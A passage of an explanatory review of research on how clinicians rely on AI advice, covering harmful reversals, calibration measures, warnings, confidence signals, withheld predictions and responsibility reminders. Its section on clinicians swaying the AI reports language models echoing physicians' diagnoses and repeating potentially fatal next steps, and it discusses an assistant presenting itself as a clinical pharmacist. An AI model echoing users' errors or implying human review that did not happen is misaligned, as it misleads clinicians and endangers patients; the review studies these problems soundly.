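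Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 23% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how often this happens. But the AI's predictions clearly had some influence, because in a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had almost as much weight as the expert's own first estimate.

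Rosbach and colleagues also set a time limit for half of the images. The time pressure didn't make harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts moved further towards the AI's predictions. Similarly, a physician with a minute to choose a dose might accept a larger error than she would with more time.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Participants | Where the AI's errors came from | What happened when the AI was wrong |
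|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Researchers planted them after ten right suggestions | Readers rated 20–46% of the mammograms correctly |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | GPT-4 made them | Radiologists followed 25–80% of the advice, depending on format |
| Küper and colleagues | Dermatologists | Researchers planted them at random | Dermatologists gave up 14% of their right answers |
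| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians | Llama 4 Scout, the model behind CORA, made them | Physicians gave up 35% of their right answers |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | A cell detector made them | Harmful reversals made up 7% of all assessments |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies counted. The mammography figures include images that radiologists would have misread alone, while the figures from Küper and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues cover only answers that physicians had initially got right. The dermatologists and pathologists had also given an answer before they saw the advice. The radiologists in the first two rows had not, which may have made them easier to sway.

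Expertise usually reduces reliance on wrong advice. More experienced readers resisted it better in the mammography, aneurysm and Columbia studies. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI in general, including when it was right. Among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, experience raised RSR but lowered RAIR, though both effects were tiny. Expertise probably also helps only when it is relevant to the question. In the experiment on the invented disease, physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge and made the same mistakes as lay people.

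How hard an answer is to check matters more than how hard the question is. A radiologist who receives a wrong diagnosis can look at the scan again. For a pathologist estimating the percentage of tumour cells, a second look may not resolve the question, because the percentage is hard to judge by eye and experts often disagree about it. An unfamiliar dose is even harder to check, unless the physician finds it in a source she trusts.

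The AI's error rate could raise or lower reliance. Frequent errors give clinicians more chances to notice that the AI makes mistakes, but only if they can recognise an error or learn the outcome. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms and 21% of the skin images, yet the radiologists deferred far more than the dermatologists. What the participants had reason to expect may explain more of the difference. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while the dermatologists had read that one answer in five would be wrong.

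The published counts don't support the idea that the dermatologists resisted the AI's errors because those errors were easy to spot. The researchers planted the errors at random, and they happened to fall on harder cases. Dermatologists' first answers were right 51% of the time on those cases, compared with 67% on the others. Planted errors may still make other studies misleading, particularly if researchers choose ones that look absurd or unusually convincing. Real AIs tend to make mistakes on difficult or unusual cases, where a doctor is unsure too, but even a randomly planted error can fall on an obvious case, where any dermatologist would spot it.

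### When a cue makes all advice more persuasive

None of these experiments gave the AI a professional title, so they can't show how much a title would increase a physician's reliance on it. We can still work out what would happen if a title made physicians more willing to accept everything the AI says.

Let *b* be the share of all cases in which the AI is right and the clinician, on her own, is wrong. Let *h* be the share in which she is right and the AI is wrong. Suppose that a title raises the chance that she accepts the AI's answer by *d* in both kinds of case. Her RAIR then rises by *d* and her RSR falls by *d*. She corrects an extra *d* × *b* of her errors and makes an extra *d* × *h* harmful reversals, so

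$$\text{change in accuracy}=d\times(b-h)$$

The cases where both are right count equally towards the clinician's accuracy and the AI's, so *b* − *h* is the AI's accuracy minus hers. A title that only makes her defer more therefore helps when the AI is more accurate than she is and does harm when it is less accurate, as in the earlier example.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA could have corrected the physician in 171 of the 736 decisions (23.2%) and misled her in 48 (6.5%). The table uses these numbers to show what a 10-point rise in acceptance would do if everything else stayed the same.

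| | In the study | With a 10-point rise in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 110 of 171 | About 127 of 171 |
| Harmful reversals | 17 of 48 | About 22 of 48 |
| Final accuracy | 82.6% | About 84.3% |

Accuracy would rise by about 1.7 percentage points, and harmful reversals would rise by more than a quarter. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad a harmful reversal is. If one does as much harm as *c* corrections do good, the net benefit is *d* × (*b* − *c* × *h*), which reaches zero when *c* = *b*/*h*. Here that is 171/48, or about 3.6. This break-even point is the same however persuasive the title is. It would be about 2.4 in Küper and colleagues' study, where the AI had more opportunities to mislead relative to its opportunities to help.

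It seems right to set *c* to 1 if the errors the assistant causes are as serious as the ones it corrects. A patient who gets the wrong dose of a blood thinner is harmed just as much whether the assistant changed her physician's mind or the physician had that dose in mind from the start. But the two kinds of error may not be equally serious. If the assistant's mistakes tended to be overdoses that cause major bleeding, while the physician's own mistakes were slightly low doses that a colleague would soon correct, a harmful reversal could easily do more harm than 3.6 corrections prevent. A hospital would have to look at the actual errors to compare their seriousness. It might also give harmful reversals extra weight because it introduced the assistant that caused them.

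A cue such as a title could increase physicians' acceptance of wrong advice more than their acceptance of right advice, making them worse at telling the two apart, and still improve their average accuracy. In Chanda and colleagues' data, accuracy would rise as long as the increase for wrong advice was less than 3.6 times the increase for right advice.

Trust seems to have made the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study more likely to accept both correct and wrong AI advice. With each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, they switched from a wrong answer to correct advice about 5 percentage points more often (RAIR) and kept a correct answer against wrong advice about 7 percentage points less often (RSR). If trust caused both differences, an extra point would raise accuracy by about half a percentage point, even though it would affect acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance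 of correct advice. The researchers measured trust after the task and didn't vary it, so the causation is uncertain.

The same title could also help one clinician and harm another. Suppose an assistant could correct a junior doctor on 25 of 100 dosing questions and mislead her on 5, but could correct a specialist pharmacist on only 4 and mislead him on 12. A 10-point rise in acceptance would raise the junior doctor's accuracy by 2 points and lower the pharmacist's by 0.8. The pharmacist may be harder to persuade, which would make both *d* and the loss of accuracy smaller for him. The junior doctor would also make about one extra harmful reversal in every 200 questions, and she could not detect this from her average accuracy, which would have improved.

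## Which designs bring clinicians' trust closer to a system's accuracy?

A title that makes a physician more likely to accept everything an AI says will help her on some questions and harm her on others, and so will a warning that makes her less likely to accept everything it says. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example puts a warning on all 100 of its answers, and this makes her 20 percentage points less likely to switch to its answer when they disagree, whether it is right or wrong. Her RAIR falls from 60% to 40%, her RSR rises from 70% to 90%, and her final accuracy drops from 79% to 77%.

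Now suppose the assistant puts warnings on 8 of the 10 answers that could mislead her and on only 5 of the 20 that could correct her. If she rejects the answers with warnings and accepts the others, both rates rise.

| | RAIR | RSR | Sum of the two | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 70% | 130% | 79% |
| The same warning on every answer | 40% | 90% | 130% | 77% |
| A warning mostly on wrong answers | 75% | 80% | 155% | 83% |

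By the standard used here, a design improves calibration if it raises the sum of RAIR and RSR. That sum is 100% for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and 200% for someone who can always tell them apart. It was about 96% for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study and about 129% for the dermatology physicians who used CORA.

The sum is an imperfect measure because it can rise without a physician getting any better at judging advice. A physician who rejects nearly all advice could raise hers by accepting the few suggestions she already finds convincing. That would still be progress, since she would be using knowledge she had been ignoring.

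Few of the trials below report both rates, and a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that a design meets the standard. None of the trials gave the AI a professional title, so their findings concern warnings, confidence, explanations and workflow.

### Warnings about AI in general

Many chatbots display the line "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better. They recruited 500 US adults from the general public. One group saw only the usual line. The others first read a set of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example health conversation and explaining what was wrong with the AI's reply. The risks were either general or specific to health, and some participants also read about how language models work. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations.

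Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, while the explanations of how language models work made no significant difference. The general warnings in Metzger and colleagues' study did not change trust, so concrete examples may matter. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model (average confidence was 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, p = 0.227).

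Participants didn't have to accept or reject any answers, so the experiment can't show whether the cards helped them tell good answers from bad. There is some evidence that the cards corrected excessive trust. Participants who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards lowered these participants' trust most, bringing it closer to that of better-informed participants. But the researchers measured knowledge with only two questions, and the better-informed participants may also have trusted the models too much or too little.

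The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a language model over a web search for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment, but had no detectable effect on preferences for emotional companionship. This difference could be what Lee and See call functional specificity, but only if language models are less reliable than web searches at the first two tasks.

One participant wrote that some replies had seemed fine until the card explained the problem. A physician reading a wrong dose has no such card. She might learn from these examples which kinds of error to look for, but the experiment didn't test that, and its participants weren't clinicians.

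### Saying how sure the model is

A system's stated confidence can help a reader judge a particular answer if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with lay readers' confidence in those answers. A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which the reader normally doesn't see.

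Readers of the models' default explanations thought the answers were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made readers more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is close to what the standard requires, but the readers were judging answers to test questions rather than treating patients.

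It is less clear that clinicians respond this way. In Spatscheck and colleagues' preliminary results, stating the adviser's confidence in each case didn't change clinicians' trust or their willingness to use the advice. Giving clinicians numbers doesn't necessarily protect them from an AI's errors either. In a study of hospital treatment described below, an AI scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, and wrong scores made clinicians much less accurate.

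People may need practice to interpret such a signal. Jabbour and colleagues, who ran the hospital study, cite Li and Steyvers (2026), who show that people can learn from experience how far to trust an AI. A physician who never finds out whether the dose was right can't learn this way. She would have to rely on someone else to have checked that, for questions like hers, answers marked "90% sure" are right nine times in ten.

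### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal of this kind on physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. All 72 physicians had training in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

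Physicians in the treatment group saw two cues about accuracy. The first was ChatGPT's general accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was specific to the case and consisted of a numerical accuracy rating for the recommendation and a coloured light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models made by different companies. The control group saw the same recommendations without either cue.

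According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, the light was to be red when the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was above that level but below 100%, and green when it was 100%. A general safety warning stayed on the screen even with a green light. Since three models will rarely all give a 100% rating, much of the correct advice probably carried an orange light, so the useful distinction would have been between red and orange.

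Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers on reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is encouraging evidence from clinicians that a design can reduce the harm from an AI's errors, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

An overall score can't show whether the physicians became more discerning or only more suspicious. Suppose physicians would be right 70% of the time alone and the AI is right half the time, as it was here. If a warning made them 30 percentage points less likely to accept the AI's advice when they disagreed with it, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would rise by 6 points. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same warning would lower their accuracy by 6 points. Separate results for correct and incorrect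 recommendations would show whether the physicians had become more discerning.

The trial also can't show which cue helped, because physicians in the treatment group saw both. ChatGPT's record on medical tests was presumably much better than 50%, so that record would have been a poor guide to these six recommendations. The coloured light seems more likely to have helped, since it could change with each recommendation.

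It might work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. Other models may easily spot a mistake inserted into an otherwise sensible recommendation, but they are less likely to spot one that they would make themselves. This is Goldman's problem of agreement again, and one of the three models listed in the registration is GPT-5.1, the version that wrote the recommendations.

### Withholding advice that may be wrong

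An assistant that can identify its doubtful answers could withhold them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this on 259 US hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. For each of these three causes, clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment.

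A non-conversational AI scored the likelihood of each condition from the chest X-ray and other patient data. Each clinician first treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's scores. For the other group, the system withheld the scores most likely to cause harm and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message.

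The researchers already knew the right diagnoses, so the system could withhold every wrong score. To make it imperfect, they also had it withhold some right scores, about 11% of all those withheld. The table covers only decisions for which the system would withhold a score.

| | Without the AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
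| Patients without the condition who got the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who didn't get the treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment without noticeably increasing missed treatment compared with showing them. But it prevented none of the extra missed treatment, so more patients went untreated than with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more dangerous error in these patients.

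The result suggests that clinicians don't decide as usual when the AI gives no answer, although researchers often evaluate systems like this with simulations that assume they do. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an answer about pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or they may have concentrated on the conditions that the AI did score. The blood-thinner assistant could cause the same problem if it recommended a dose but gave no answer about an interaction with another drug, because the physician might conclude that there was no interaction.

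Fatigue or haste might also explain some of the missed treatment, since the cases without AI always came first and clinicians might have treated fewer conditions later in the survey. That would fit the similar increase in both groups, but it fits less well with the results for clinicians who had used clinical decision support before. With scores withheld, their rate of missed treatment was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for the other clinicians. Those subgroups were too small for a reliable comparison, and the experienced users were also more likely to be older and to be physicians.

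The effect of withholding the wrong scores also seemed to depend on clinicians' training. Showing these scores lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and withholding them recovered 13 of those points. Physicians lost 10 points and recovered only 2.

A real assistant would have to estimate which of its answers were wrong. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 questions and withholds the 20 answers it rates least likely to be right. If 10 of those are wrong and 10 right, the error rate among the answers the physician sees falls from 20% to 12.5%, but she loses 10 right answers. She may also trust the remaining answers too much because she believes the assistant has removed its mistakes.

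### Explaining a biased model

A developer can show how the model reached a doubtful prediction instead of hiding it. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), tested whether such explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. The patients again had acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians saw predictions from deliberately biased models, for example ones biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in elderly people. Some of these clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

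The biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and the explanations didn't significantly reduce this effect. An explanation can help a clinician catch an error only if it looks different from the explanation of a right answer and the clinician notices the difference. For example, a clinician can't tell from a highlighted area of a lung image that the model is biased against older patients. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

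The same is true of citations, which misled the dermatology physicians most when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. An explanation meets the standard only if it makes wrong advice less convincing than right advice. An explanation that makes both more convincing has the same effect as a title.

### Who should answer first?

A developer can also change when the clinician sees the advice. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before accepting an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions on lay people making decisions about food. Participants had to request the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or make their own choice before seeing it.

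These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the AI's suggestion with an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most, so a hospital that chose its assistant by staff ratings might choose badly. Reducing over-reliance also meets only half of the standard, since people who accept fewer suggestions overall, including correct ones, will follow fewer wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues note that the effects of cognitive forcing vary with the task and the user.

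In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two orders of working with an AI. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first worked alone, using ordinary resources such as Google and UpToDate, then gave the AI both the case and their answers.

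In both groups, the system could then produce a table comparing the two opinions. The table showed where the physician and the AI agreed or disagreed, and listed reasons for and against each diagnosis. Physicians could question the system before giving their final answers.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The 75% came from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so part of their rise to 82% could come from reconsidering the case. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (p = 0.22), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

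This result is compatible with the Columbia study described earlier, in which physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Deferring more would raise scores here, because the AI alone averaged 87%. If scores on these cases behaved like simple accuracy, the AI's advantage over unaided physicians would be 12 points. If seeing the AI first then made physicians 25 percentage points more likely to accept any of its advice, their scores would rise by 3 points, the whole difference between the two groups. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that seeing the AI first helped physicians recognise its mistakes.

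Among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12. In 11 of those 12 cases they lost only one point out of four. These falls can't be counted as harmful reversals, because the AI's advice in those cases may not have been wrong. Without knowing how often its advice was right, one can't calculate RAIR or RSR.

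### When the clinician sways the AI

Asking physicians to answer first has another disadvantage if the assistant can see their answers, because it may repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. The researchers had told the AI to do its own analysis, but it apparently didn't always do so.

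If a physician tells the assistant that she plans to halve the dose, it may therefore just repeat her opinion. Its agreement should reassure her very little, because an assistant that tends to repeat her answer will also repeat many of her mistakes.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the problem in simulations without clinicians. They gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight language models. They presented each case on its own, with an expert's reasoning, or with misleading reasoning that left out the right diagnosis.

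Misleading reasoning lowered the models' rate of including the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for one version of Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o. Expert reasoning raised the rate by 20.4 points, but some of that gain probably came from models repeating the expert's list, which contained the right diagnosis.

The misleading reasoning also included next steps that could harm the patient. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. When the researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the figure fell to 5.3%. Clinicians in a hurry won't run a question 20 times, but a developer could automate this.

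Simply telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy lost to the misleading reasoning, in all three models tested, and kept the benefits of expert reasoning. A physician might therefore get a better second opinion by writing "I'm considering half the dose but I'm not sure" than by stating her decision.

Having the physician and the AI answer separately before comparing their answers would keep each from influencing the other. Neither group in the "tool to teammate" trial did this, because the physicians in one group had seen the AI's answers and the AI in the other group had seen the physicians'. A system could record the physician's first answer, keep it from the AI until the AI has answered, and then show her the comparison. This would take longer than asking the AI a single question, so it would suit difficult diagnoses better than routine dosing questions.

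### Reminding physicians who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether statements about responsibility change how physicians use advice. They randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, rated their confidence, and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could change their own.

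One group read that the physician had full responsibility, and another read that responsibility was shared equally. In a third, "dynamic" group, reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such intervention.

| Group | Final diagnoses that were right | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
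| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians who got reminders when they disagreed with the AI were 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (p = 0.004). Sharing responsibility equally with the AI significantly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy, and it may have lowered accuracy too (p = 0.07). Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians may have felt less need to check the AI, but didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt.

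Physicians given the reminder and those given equal responsibility agreed with the AI's reasoning and changed their diagnoses at statistically similar rates, and their first diagnoses were about equally accurate. Yet the reminder group's final diagnoses were 22 points more accurate. This may be because they chose better occasions to change their diagnoses, which is what a well-calibrated design should achieve. Of all the trials here, this one comes closest to showing that effect in clinicians.

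It still isn't proof, because the results don't separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. Groups of 24 physicians also give only rough estimates of how often they changed their diagnoses. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the reminders could lose their effect once physicians have seen them many times.

The confidence measure compares physicians' confidence with the accuracy of their own final diagnoses, so it doesn't measure trust in the AI. The mismatch of 0.040 is also surprisingly small. A physician with a 72% chance of being right on each of ten cases would differ from her expected score by about 11 percentage points on average, just by luck. The physicians may have known fairly precisely which cases they had got right, or overconfidence and underconfidence may have partly cancelled out in the calculation.

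### Asking physicians whether the AI is right

A simpler option is to ask clinicians to judge each piece of advice without further help. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 cases and had three minutes for each. Each case came with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI that takes patients' histories, and the list included the right diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

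The question didn't help. Those ten physicians diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others (p = 0.27). The study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it does show why the question might fail. The physicians thought the right diagnosis was on the list in 87 of 100 cases where it was and in 64 of 100 cases where it wasn't. A "yes" therefore had a likelihood ratio of

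$$\frac{87/100}{64/100}\approx 1.4$$

This is close to the figure of 1.5 for the dermatology physicians' judgements of citations. After a "yes", the chance that the list contained the right diagnosis rose only from 50% to 58%. A "no" was more informative, lowering that chance to 27%, but the physicians said "no" in only 49 of 200 cases.

Asking physicians to judge the AI's lists of diagnoses may even have increased their trust. Those who had judged the lists later gave a typical estimate of 72.5% for the AI's accuracy, compared with 45% among the others. The true figure was 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.12), but it is a reason not to assume that reflection makes people more sceptical. Looking through ten plausible diagnoses for the right one may make the AI seem more accurate.

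Sakamoto and colleagues also found that physicians made the right diagnosis more often when they had judged the list correctly (54.5% against 20.8%). Medical knowledge would improve both results, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list. The difference therefore does not show that better judgement of the AI caused better diagnoses.

These physicians had to judge the AI without any new evidence about it. Physicians in the traffic-light trial got a rating for each recommendation, and those in the "tool to teammate" trial could get reasons for and against each diagnosis. This difference may explain why those trials found improvements and this one didn't, although the three trials differed in many other ways.

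### What an assistant could say about itself

The blood-thinner assistant could replace "As your clinical pharmacist" with this description: "This is an AI system, and no pharmacist has checked this answer. In an outside audit, this version gave the right dose for 95% of adults with healthy kidneys and 70% of adults with kidney failure. The first paper supports a lower dose in moderate kidney disease but didn't include patients as ill as yours, so the dose below is the model's inference." The percentages are invented, but a developer could obtain real ones.

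The opening sentence identifies the system as AI. Like a standard disclaimer, it can't help the physician tell a right dose from a wrong one, but it could keep the physician from wrongly believing that a pharmacist was involved. Many models are more likely to disclose that they are AI when given permission to do so, but none of the trials above tested how this disclosure affects clinicians' reliance.

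The audit results tell the clinician which kinds of question the assistant handles well. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time for patients with healthy kidneys and 70% of the time for the others, while she would be right 75% of the time for both groups and sees equal numbers of each. If she knew only the assistant's overall accuracy of 82.5%, she might reasonably defer to it on every question and would then be right 82.5% of the time. If she knew its accuracy for each group, she could defer to it for patients with healthy kidneys and rely on herself for the others, which would make her right 85% of the time.

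The sentences about the paper show the clinician which part of this recommendation the source supports and which part the model added, so she knows what to check. In the dermatology study, physicians often missed that difference when they read the passages themselves. But the model's sentences could also be wrong, for example by describing a paper as covering patients it had excluded. A developer would need to test how often that happens.

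| Part of the description | What it could help a clinician judge | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI, and no pharmacist checked the answer | Who produced the advice | No test of the effect on clinicians' reliance |
| Its tested scope and record | Which kinds of question to trust it on | Partly tested: the traffic-light trial showed a general accuracy record together with a signal for each case |
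| What the source shows and what the model infers | Whether this answer has support | Clinicians have been tested with citations, but not with this distinction |

Telling clinicians how accurate a system is may not be enough to change what they do. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study read that their AI was 80% accurate and still rejected most of its corrections. Most of the physicians in Hussain's myeloma study couldn't describe how the developers had validated the model, even after reading about it. Short statements about accuracy for the patient's own group might work better than a general figure, but that is a guess.

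A physician with one minute also may not read four sentences before every dose. Liu and Wu's result suggests showing the most important information when a disagreement arises. If she entered her own dose first, the assistant could show the limits of its evidence only when its dose differed from hers. But she would then get no warning if the two doses matched and were both wrong.
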